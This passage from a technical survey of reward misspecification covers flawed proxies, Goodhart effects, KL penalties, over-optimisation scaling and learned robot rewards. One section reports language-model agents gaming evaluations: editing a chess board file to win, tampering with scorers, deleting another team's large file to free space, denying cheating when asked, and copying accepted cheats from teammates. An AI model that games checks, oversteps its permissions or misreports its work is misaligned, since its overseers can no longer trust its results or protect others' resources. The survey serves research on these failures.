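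The guarantee covers how the policies rank, but not which of them training finds. Training rarely reaches the best policy, and shaping is meant to change which policies it finds along the way. Shaping also does not fix the underlying reward. With potential-based hints, the greenhouse controller could still let the crop die at 22 degrees without penalty. If the boat's score had consisted only of potential-based hints, the boat would have gained no advantage from circling or from finishing.

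### Checking driving rewards with arithmetic

Simple sums can reveal a bad reward before anyone trains on it. Suppose a self-driving car scores 100 for a finished trip, −1,000 for a crash and 0 for staying parked. If p is the chance of a crash, the average score for a trip is:

100(1 − p) − 1,000p = 100 − 1,100p

This is above zero until p reaches 1/11, so despite the seemingly severe penalty, a car that crashes on one trip in twelve scores higher than a car that never leaves the garage. To move the break-even point to one crash in 10,000 trips, the designer would need a penalty of about a million. But a beginner that still crashes often would then score highest by staying parked, and might never learn to drive.

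Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, developed eight sanity checks for reward functions and applied them to 19 publications, including every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they had found in the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They examined ten of the 19 in detail. They found several kinds of bad design common across the papers. The publications were research, so the findings are limited evidence about cars on public roads, but they show that peer review had not filtered out faulty rewards.

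Recent driving rewards can fail such checks too. Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Attention*, compared three simulated drivers that differed only in their rewards:

| Reward | Terms at each step | Accuracy | Attention to the planned route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | −1 each for a collision, leaving the road or running a red light | 96.7% | 7.1% |
| Minimal | Basic, plus 0.2 for any progress and −0.2 for leaving the route | 97.3% | 33.5% |
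| Complete | Minimal, plus terms for comfort, speeding and nearness to a collision | 97.4% | 16.4% |

Under the basic reward, a car that stands still somewhere safe scores 0, and driving can't score higher. The minimal reward can instead favor a car that crashes over one that stays parked. It gives 0.2 points for each step with any forward progress, and a test run lasts up to 80 steps, or eight seconds, so a perfect run earns 16 points. Leaving aside discounting, a car that makes progress for four seconds and then crashes earns 40 × 0.2 − 1 = 7 points, so it scores more than a parked car even if it crashes on every run. Crawling also earns as much as driving at a normal speed, because the reward doesn't depend on how far the car moves in each step.

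These sums show how the formulas rank behaviour, not how the trained models drove. All three models had similar accuracy on the benchmark, but they had learned to use their inputs differently. The share of attention weight that the first layer put on the planned route varied almost fivefold between models, although the basic model's figure comes from only three scenarios. Across the 50 scenarios used to compare the other two, the complete model's runs ended early eight times because of collisions or leaving the road, and the minimal model's never did. The sample is small, but it is a reason to doubt that adding terms always makes a reward safer.

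Researchers can partly guard against a misspecified reward by measuring success separately from it. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 papers that use the CARLA driving simulator. The usual performance measures include success rate, collision rate and deviation from the lane. Researchers can calculate these regardless of the reward used in training. A car that has learned to crawl or stay parked would have a good collision rate but a poor success rate.

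Reward design is still mostly trial and error, according to Ma and colleagues, who tried to automate it for the racing game Gran Turismo 7. A language model writes several candidate rewards from a short description of the task. A filter then compares each candidate with earlier judgements about which of two stretches of driving was better, and computes:

σ = (agreements − disagreements) / number of pairs

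A reward that agrees with every judgement scores 1, and one that is no better than chance scores about 0. The system trains agents only on the highest-scoring rewards. A vision-language model then picks the best agent from video and driving data, and a person comments on that agent before the next round. The resulting agents were competitive with GT Sophy, a superhuman racing agent trained with a reward that experts had refined over time.

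Filtering rewards before training catches some bad ones early and saves a lot of computing, since a production version of GT Sophy takes about ten days to train. But the filter relies on the vision-language model's judgements, so if the model consistently ranks the wrong kind of driving higher, the filter will keep rewards that encourage it.

### Nine flawed rewards and more capable policies

Pan and colleagues carried out the first systematic study of how reward hacking changes as policies become more capable. They used four simulations, in which a policy controlled some of the cars on a road network, set the level of social distancing during a COVID-19 epidemic, flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid, or gave insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes based on noisy readings from a glucose monitor. For each simulation, the researchers wrote a "true" reward to represent the intended goal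 and one or more flawed proxies. They trained policies on a proxy and then scored them with the true reward.

Their main way of varying capability was to change the size of the neural networks, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000 depending on the simulation:

| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall as models grew? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalty too small | No |
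| Traffic | Lane-change penalty too small | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of journey time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes, suddenly |
| COVID-19 | Health given too little weight | No |
| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement given too little weight | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No |
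| Glucose | Health risk in place of cost | Yes, but not suddenly |

Only one of the four wrong weights lowered the true reward, compared with four of the five other flaws. Nine cases that the researchers chose themselves are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that measuring the wrong thing is worse than weighting the right things imperfectly.

The sudden drops happened when larger models learned a different kind of behaviour. In the traffic simulation, cars controlled by small models merged onto the highway and slowed the other cars a little, whereas those controlled by larger models stopped on the ramp, which raised the average speed but left their passengers stuck. The small models' results would have given little warning of this, so the researchers also proposed a task of detecting such policies before use.

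Other ways of adding capability had similar effects. When the researchers let traffic policies control acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed about the same but the true reward fell. In Riverraid, longer training raised both rewards at first, but the true reward later declined. In the epidemic task, where the proxy reward was missing a term, more random testing gave the policy better information but slightly lowered the true reward.

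The failures also occurred with proxies that were not obviously bad. The researchers measured the correlation between the proxy and true rewards over 30 runs of a policy. It was negative only for the proxy that replaced journey time with average speed. For the others it was positive, often strongly, and was higher early in training than at the end. A designer who checks a proxy on weak policies may therefore trust it too much.

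Some of the harm is open to debate, because the researchers decided what the true reward was. In the epidemic, larger models imposed restrictions sooner, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. The true reward fell because it also included a penalty for the political damage of restricting people before they could see a crisis. A public-health official might well prefer the larger models' policy. In the glucose simulation, larger models reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. The extra insulin cost more than it saved in emergency visits, at $0.32 a unit and $1,350 a visit. Many patients would still choose the extra treatment if they could afford it. The harm in the traffic case is much clearer, because no driver wants to wait on a ramp indefinitely.

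A theoretical result suggests that almost any proxy can fail in this way. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls a pair of reward functions hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise one reward while lowering the other. If policies can choose their actions at random in any proportion, the only unhackable pairs are those that rank all policies alike and those in which one reward is constant, and so useless for training. But the theorem proves only that such a switch exists, and training may never make it. In four of Pan and colleagues' nine cases, larger models did not lower the true reward.

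### Reward hacking in current language models

Pan and colleagues expected reward hacking to grow as models became more capable, unless developers took countermeasures. An experiment in 2025 seemed to support this. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes how Palisade Research told language models to beat Stockfish, a chess program too strong for them. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to hack the game in 36 per cent of its runs, and the later o3 did so in 88 per cent, for instance by editing the file that stored the board. The test was extreme because o3 never won a game fairly and could succeed only by cheating.

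In December 2026, news reports said that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than their rivals' models. The reports drew on the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests from the AI security company Gray Swan. The tracker covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary as forms of cheating. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. The request lacked a term for protecting files in use, which any colleague would have taken for granted.

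The tracker's own pages give the rates for GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 below. The others come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the same tests:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
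| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Some of the most capable models cheated least, so greater capability does not always mean more cheating. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so the models are unlikely to have already learned the answers. But an average can hide a weakness, because a model that cheated in 20 per cent of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also score 0.8 per cent.

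These results are compatible with those of Pan and colleagues, who held a flawed reward fixed and changed the size of the model. Developers of commercial models also change the data, the rewards and the safety training from one model to the next, and the large gaps between companies suggest that these choices matter a great deal. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, adds support for this. It tested 13 models on tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a check or altering the code that evaluates the work. The rate at which models took shortcuts ranged from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for a model in DeepSeek's R1 series. A comparison of two closely related DeepSeek models linked the higher rates to reinforcement learning.

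Other tests from 2026 are less reassuring. In July, the UK AI Security Institute reported that all five leading models it tested on cybersecurity tasks had cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked, as Constantin (2026) wrote in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The rates could still be low, since a model that cheated only occasionally would count among the five.

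The strongest contrary evidence comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents worked in teams that shared a record of submissions, and some learned that any work that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Of these, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before the record held anything to copy. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated, including agents of a kind that rarely cheated alone.

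After an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34 per cent of agents still cheated. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen only an empty record.

Vaid's rates and Gray Swan's are not directly comparable, because the tasks, models and definitions of cheating differ. Still, telling agents that passing the visible tests is enough is close to telling them that the proxy is the goal, and many real projects accept code on a similar basis. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Low cheating rates among agents working alone may therefore be a poor guide to how often agents cheat in teams.

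## Why harder optimisation widens the gap between proxy and goal

A flawed proxy may do little harm until an optimiser searches for high scores, and the harm often grows as the search intensifies. Manheim and Garrabrant describe four ways this happens.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Choosing the candidates with the highest scores also tends to favour those whose scores were raised by error. Extremal Goodhart occurs when the highest scores lie outside the range in which designers observed the link between proxy and goal. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so its readings stop tracking storm damage. Causal Goodhart occurs when acting on the world changes the link. If developers use wind speeds to decide where to put windmills, enough windmills in one place will alter the wind there. Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with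 its own aims. In one story, possibly a legend, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras for the reward.

Noise and extreme values can cause failures even when someone only picks from a fixed list, but causal failures require a system that acts, such as the greenhouse controller that warms its own thermometer. Several of these failures can occur in one system at once, but they are easier to understand separately, and noise is the simplest.

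### Choosing the best of 1,000 seedlings

Suppose the growers choose one seedling out of 1,000 with a sensor that measures vigour imperfectly:

U = V + X

The sensor reading U, which serves as the proxy, is the sum of the seedling's true vigour V and an error X. V and X are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Their variances add, so U has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.24 on average, so the highest of 1,000 sensor readings averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6.

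The winning seedling's true vigour is only about 2.3. V and X have the same distribution and contribute to the sum in the same way, so on average each accounts for half of any given reading. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula, which for quantities with a mean of zero is:

E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

More seedlings mean a larger gap between the reading and the truth:

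| Seedlings | Best reading | True vigour of that seedling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

When growers pick the seedling with the highest sensor reading, comparing more seedlings gets them a better one on average, but its true vigour falls further short of its reading. A noisier sensor widens this gap because it raises the highest reading while making the chosen seedling worse on average. Suppose true vigour and sensor error are independent and normally distributed with mean 0, and have standard deviations of 1 and 2. The highest of 1,000 readings then averages 7.2, while the chosen seedling's true vigour averages 1.4.

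*Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that this form of Goodhart's law is the easiest to overcome, using Bayes' theorem. Here that means halving every reading, which corrects the growers' expectations but doesn't change their choice, because the same seedling still ranks first. The correction changes the choice only if some readings are noisier than others. A reading of 4 with an error variance of 3 gives an expected vigour of 1, while a reading of 3 with an error variance of 1 gives 1.5, so the growers should take the seedling with the lower reading.

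### Errors with heavy tails

The result is very different if errors are rare but huge. Suppose the sensor is exact, except that one reading in 1,000 is a glitch, a random number between zero and a million. A glitch has nothing to do with vigour, so when one wins, the growers get a seedling that is no better than average:

| Seedlings | Chance of at least one glitch | Expected vigour of the winner |
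|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.0 |

Searching harder helps at first, but eventually the growers might as well pick at random.

The glitches resemble a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, the cause is usually one extreme value rather than two fairly large ones. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses a proxy U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error, as selection is restricted to candidates scoring above an ever higher threshold. The paper proves that if the error is independent of the true value and has a heavy tail, and the true value has a sufficiently lighter one, the selected candidates' average true value falls back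 to the average for the whole population, so the gain from selection disappears. If the error's tail is thin enough, as with a normal distribution, and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value rises without limit.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

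Thin tails are not enough if the size of the error depends on the true value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true value is standard normal, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true value is between −1 and 1 and is otherwise zero. If the true value is a seedling's vigour, the sensor is exact for the best plants and noisy for middling ones. A seedling measured exactly must be eight standard deviations above the mean to read 8, but a middling one can read 8 with an error of about four standard deviations. The highest readings therefore come almost entirely from seedlings with a vigour of at most 1, even though the errors average zero at every level of vigour.

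### KL divergence and the exponential formula

Developers often try to limit such failures by keeping the optimised policy close to a base policy, the one they had before optimising against the proxy. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln[P(x) / Q(x)]

Q(x) is the probability of outcome x under the base policy, P(x) is its probability under the new policy, and the sum covers all outcomes. The divergence is zero if the policies are the same. It grows as the new policy favours outcomes that the base policy rarely produces, and it is infinite if the new policy produces an outcome that the base policy never produces. Going from a fair coin to one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time gives a divergence of 0.37. Picking the best of n samples gives a divergence of about ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 for n = 1,000.

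Developers then train the policy to maximise the expected reward minus a penalty:

E[r(x)] − β × D(P‖Q)

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best P, consider moving a tiny amount of probability from outcome a to outcome b. For each unit of probability moved, the expected reward changes by r(b) − r(a), and the penalty changes by:

β × (ln[P(b)/Q(b)] − ln[P(a)/Q(a)])

At the optimum no such move can help, so the two changes are equal. This holds for every pair of outcomes, which means that r(x) − β ln[P(x)/Q(x)] must be the same number for all of them. Solving for P(x) gives:

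P(x) = Q(x) × e^(r(x)/β) / Z

Each outcome's new probability is its old probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then divided by the constant Z so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

In the greenhouse, suppose the base policy heats the whole house evenly on 90 per cent of nights, for an average reward of −2. On 9.9 per cent of nights it leaves the heater off, for −3. On one night in 1,000 it happens to warm only the thermometer, for the maximum reward of 0. The formula gives these shares of nights:

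| Penalty β | Even heating | No heating | Thermometer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 95.4% | 3.9% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 93.0% | 1.4% | 5.6% |
| 0.25 | 23.2% | less than 0.1% | 76.8% |

A fairly strong penalty improves the policy, mostly by reducing the number of nights without heat. Halving the penalty twice makes tampering dominant. One outcome becomes more likely than another when its reward advantage exceeds β times the logarithm of how many times rarer it was before optimisation. Here, warming the thermometer earns 2 more reward than even heating and was 900 times rarer, so it becomes the more likely outcome when β falls below 2 / ln 900, or about 0.29. A test at β = 0.5 would give little indication of this change.

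With the seedlings' normal distributions, the penalty works well. Multiplying by the exponential shifts both V and X upwards by 1/β, and the divergence D is 1/β². The expected reading is therefore 2√D and the expected vigour is √D. The proxy gain is twice the true gain however far optimisation goes, but the true gain keeps growing.

A penalty on divergence from the base policy can fail completely when rewards under that policy have a heavy upper tail. Kwa and colleagues prove that, in this case, some policy has an arbitrarily high expected reward and a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. For example, if the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³, a policy that gets more than 1,000 in 1 per cent of runs, and otherwise behaves like the base policy, raises the expected reward by about 10 or more at a divergence of 0.15. A policy that gets more than a million in one run in 100,000 gains at least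 as much at a divergence of 0.0003. If the extreme rewards are errors and the true value has a light tail, a policy this close to the base policy does almost no better than it on the intended goal.

The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training may not find them. The few reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested also seemed to have light tails. They searched for text that one of the models would score unusually highly, and the best text they found was so improbable that producing it 1 per cent of the time would have required a divergence of 13.35 for a gain of less than 0.03. But they checked only a tiny part of the possible text, and a light-tailed reward only suggests that its errors are light-tailed too.

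### Goals with an omitted attribute

A proxy measured without noise can still omit part of the goal. In an invented example, a robot divides ten hours of work a day between picking tomatoes and weeding, and its reward counts only the hours of picking. The value to the growers is the square root of the hours spent picking plus the square root of the hours spent weeding, so each extra hour on a task is worth less than the one before. The robot starts with one hour of picking and nine of weeding, which gives a value of 4. As it picks more, the value rises to a maximum of 4.47 at five hours each, then falls. The reward is highest at ten hours of picking, where the value is 3.16, lower than at the start.

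Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this result. Their main assumptions are:

- The designers care about several attributes of the world, and more of each is better.
- The attributes compete for limited resources.
- The proxy rises with every attribute it includes, leaves out at least one, and never changes.
- The system continues until the proxy is as high as it can be.
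- For any level of value, the possible states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.

If the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the system could lower that attribute a little further to raise one that the proxy includes. By the main theorem, for any level of value, however low, the designers will end up below it if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, which leaves them worse off than if they had never switched the system on.

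That last condition determines how bad the result is. The robot cannot weed for less than zero hours, so the loss stops at 3.16. An omitted attribute such as soil health or human safety could fall much further.

The theorem also applies only when the system fully optimises a fixed proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that small steps help if the system wastes nothing and the proxy includes the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. In the tomato example, every hour moved to picking is an improvement until the fifth. The designers could then change the proxy if they notice in time.

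### Why almost every pair of rewards is hackable

The definition of a hackable pair in the last section comes from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), also published as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*. A pair of rewards is unhackable if switching policies never raises one reward while lowering the other.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, the proxy and the owner's goal are a hackable pair, because cleaning just the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen but earns the owner 1 point instead of 2. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, and the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, the pair is unhackable. A higher proxy score then requires cleaning at least one more of those two rooms, which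 makes up for the point lost if the kitchen is left dirty.

This no longer holds if the robot can act randomly. Suppose it cleans only the kitchen, which gives a proxy score of 0 and a true value of 1. If it switches to cleaning only the bedroom, and only half the time, the average proxy score rises to 0.5 and the average true value falls to 0.5.

If two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. A system can mix these two policies by tossing a weighted coin before each run, following the best policy with probability q and the worst policy otherwise. As q goes from 0 to 1, both average rewards rise linearly from their minimum to their maximum.

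For any other policy, some value q₁ makes the mixture equally good under the first reward, and some value q₂ does so under the second. If q₁ and q₂ differ, a mixture with q halfway between them is better than the policy under one reward and worse under the other, so the pair is hackable. If q₁ equals q₂ for every policy, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

Skalse and colleagues use a harder proof for policies that choose afresh at every step instead of tossing one coin. They also show that the result holds when only policies that score close to the maximum are considered. Useful unhackable pairs always exist when the system chooses from a finite list of policies, as the cleaning robot did before it could act at random.

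### Low average error in a learned reward

When developers learn a reward function from data, they usually check its average error on outcomes from the base policy. A low average error does not guarantee a good policy, because an outcome that occurs with probability p adds only p times its error to the average. The average error can be 0.01 even if an outcome that occurs once in 10,000 runs scores 100 points too high. If true rewards range from 0 to 1, a policy that maximises the learned reward and can choose any outcome will choose that one every time, even if it is the worst available.

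The best outcome is guaranteed to get the highest score if every outcome's reward is off by less than half the gap between the best outcome and the second best. But a low average error ensures this only if it is small compared with the probability of the rarest outcome. Kwa and colleagues count more than 10^2000 possible texts in a fairly short stretch of output, so no realistic average error would be low enough for a language model.

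A KL penalty does not necessarily solve this. Suppose an outcome has a probability of one in 10,000 and is scored 100 points too high. To stop it from dominating the policy, the penalty coefficient β would have to be about 11. With true rewards between 0 and 1, training under a penalty that strong would change the relative odds of any two correctly scored outcomes by at most 10 per cent, so the policy would learn almost nothing.

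Zhu and colleagues proved a related result in 2023 for rewards learned from comparisons. As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarises it, a policy trained on the unmodified fitted reward can fail even when the fitting method converges on the right answer. A policy trained on a pessimistic version of that reward succeeds if the data cover the relevant outcomes well enough.

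### Whether worst cases are typical

One objection is that these theorems show what can go wrong with a proxy rather than what usually does. Skalse and colleagues partly agree, and call their own definition arguably too strict because it counts switches between policies that training would never make. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find a way to stop climate change, so it hardly matters that its reward would rank such a policy too low.

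Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call the requirement "clearly too restrictive" and ask whether a proxy correlates with the true reward under the base policy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, note that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers can typically fix the objective. But they prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective about outcomes will cause a catastrophe. Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, and limiting capability by the right amount produces valuable results.

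The objection is correct about frequency, since none of the theorems gives the probability that an ordinary proxy will fail. They are more useful for ruling out bad reasons for confidence in a proxy, such as that its average error is low or that it leaves out only one thing. Experiments are needed to find out how soon a typical proxy fails.

### Over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2022, on language models. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict which of two answers the gold model would score higher. Then they optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

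The gold score typically rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score continued to rise. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

Best of n samples: R = d × (a − b × d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. In the first formula, the score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a/b, where the divergence is four times its value at the peak. The researchers chose this formula using data with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

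Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so the gold score held up for longer. A larger policy did not make the problem worse, although Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold score at nearly the same divergence, whereas larger models failed suddenly in some of Pan and colleagues' simulations. A KL penalty had no measurable benefit beyond that of stopping training earlier, but Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

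Independent normal noise cannot explain the fall, since the seedlings' true vigour never declined under such noise. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better because this was true of its training answers, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than any of those. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the proxy's errors depend on the true value, so that outputs which exploit an error also tend to be bad. The two explanations are compatible.

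*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues, reports a similar decline in models trained directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model, sometimes before one full pass through the data. When there is a separate reward model, retraining it on fresh feedback slows the decline, but each round brings a smaller gain. Other researchers showed that for a broad class of methods that select among finished outputs, performance inevitably rises and then falls.

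Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. In their theoretical model, the largest possible gain in true reward grows roughly in proportion to:

√min(ln M, K)

M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and K is the permitted KL divergence. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and provide no information about the rest, so even a perfect judge could only pick the best of those answers. The best of many normal draws improves very slowly as their number grows. If every answer were relevant to every question, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the limit set by the data by only about 37 per cent. The rule also implies that developers should let K grow with the logarithm of M, because a smaller K wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

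In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the square root of log M fitted the peak gains closely, and far better than M or its square root did. For the smallest proxies, log M fitted about as well, so the evidence that the gains grow slowly is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula. The experiments selected and reweighted existing answers instead of training new policies, and they again used a model in place of human judges.

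Gao and colleagues also warned that their curves might no longer apply once models could deliberately manipulate the proxy, which they thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do. Agents that edit the file or code that scores them, as some have in recent tests, may therefore fail much more suddenly than these smooth curves suggest.

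## Rewards learned from camera images and human judgement

When nobody can write a formula for success, developers can train a model to score a robot's attempts from video and use the score as the reward. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early failure of this approach. People watched a robot on a screen and judged its attempts to grasp objects. Instead of grasping the object, the robot learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like grasping from that angle.

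Dharna and colleagues note that the judges had a single view of the scene. From that view, a hand in front of an object looked much like a hand around it, so an honest judge could reward either. The researchers added thick white lines to the picture to help the judges estimate depth, which corrected this particular illusion.

### Fitting a reward to people's choices

Christiano, Leike and colleagues set out the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They asked people to compare attempts rather than score them because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons. The policy starts by acting at random. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network learns a reward function that explains these choices, and the policy trains on that reward. Its new behaviour provides the next clips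 to compare.

To predict a choice, the network adds up its rewards over each clip, which gives the totals R₁ and R₂:

P(person prefers clip 1) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If the totals are 2 and 1, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is 73 per cent. Training reduces the log loss on the choices people made. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which lowers the prediction to 71 per cent.

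The method needs little human time. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, while the policy gathered about 70 hours of experience. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons gave results nearly as good as training on the true reward.

A reward network computes its reward from camera images, so two situations that look the same get the same reward. If a real grasp and a hovering hand are indistinguishable on camera, more human comparisons of images from that camera won't lead the network to give them different rewards.

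The learned reward is also unreliable for behaviour unlike anything in the clips. When the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training, agents playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies. Collecting comparisons throughout training helps to correct such errors, but it requires people to keep judging clips until training ends.

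### Reward models for robot video

Researchers have since built general reward models that could replace the human judge. Researchers often start from a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, and train it further on videos of robots.

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained models that take an instruction and a video of an attempt and give a progress score from 1 to 5. Existing robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so the researchers created failures by cutting successful videos short and pairing videos with the wrong instructions. A robot that puts a pepper in a pot, for example, has failed if the instruction was to clean the pot. Without these failures, the average error of their smaller model rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

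In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same name on over a million videos from 21 kinds of robot. The model learns three things together. For successful attempts, it predicts the robot's progress at each frame, which rises steadily to 1, and whether the task is complete. For pairs of videos, it predicts which attempt is better. These comparisons let the model learn from failed attempts, because nobody has to decide how much progress a failed attempt made.

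Lee and colleagues tested their larger model, RoboReward-8B, on a real robot arm, with 20 trials for each figure:

| Source of the reward | Toy moved onto a towel | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

The order matches the models' accuracy on recorded videos. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the policies trained on it. They concluded that accuracy on recorded videos is a good guide to how useful a reward model will be.

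In a separate test by Liang and colleagues, training with Robometer raised a robot's success rate from 20 to 85 per cent within 45 minutes, compared with 55 per cent for a smaller RoboReward model. They traced the difference to RoboReward often giving its maximum score when the robot had picked up the wrong object.

### High scores without success

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to assemble a nut, using a vision-language model to classify whether each attempt had succeeded. The reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. The model often classified an attempt as successful too early, for instance while the robot was still picking up the part.

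Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, compared reward models on 40 tasks, with robots that began by moving at random and had no other source of reward. The robots reached a success rate of at least 50 per cent on seven tasks with GPT-5 as the judge, on five with Gemini, and on 24 with the researchers' own model, SOLE-R1. When training with GPT-5 or Gemini failed, the usual cause was reward hacking. SOLE-R1's failures more often came from rewards that were too flat or noisy to learn from.

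All the models missed brief events, misjudged objects that were partly out of view, and gave partial credit when an object was merely close to its goal. SOLE-R1 became easier to exploit when the researchers trained it only on videos of experts, which fits Lee and colleagues' finding that reward models need to learn from failures.

Policies trained with Robometer almost never succeeded at most of these tasks, although the reward model had worked well in tests by its developers, Liang and colleagues. Those tests started with a policy that could already do the task some of the time. A reward model may therefore be good enough to improve an existing skill but too weak to teach one from scratch.

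Developers can catch a complete failure by checking whether the robot does its job. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a fault that this check misses, because the fault grows while the robot gets better at its job.

### Opening the wrong drawer

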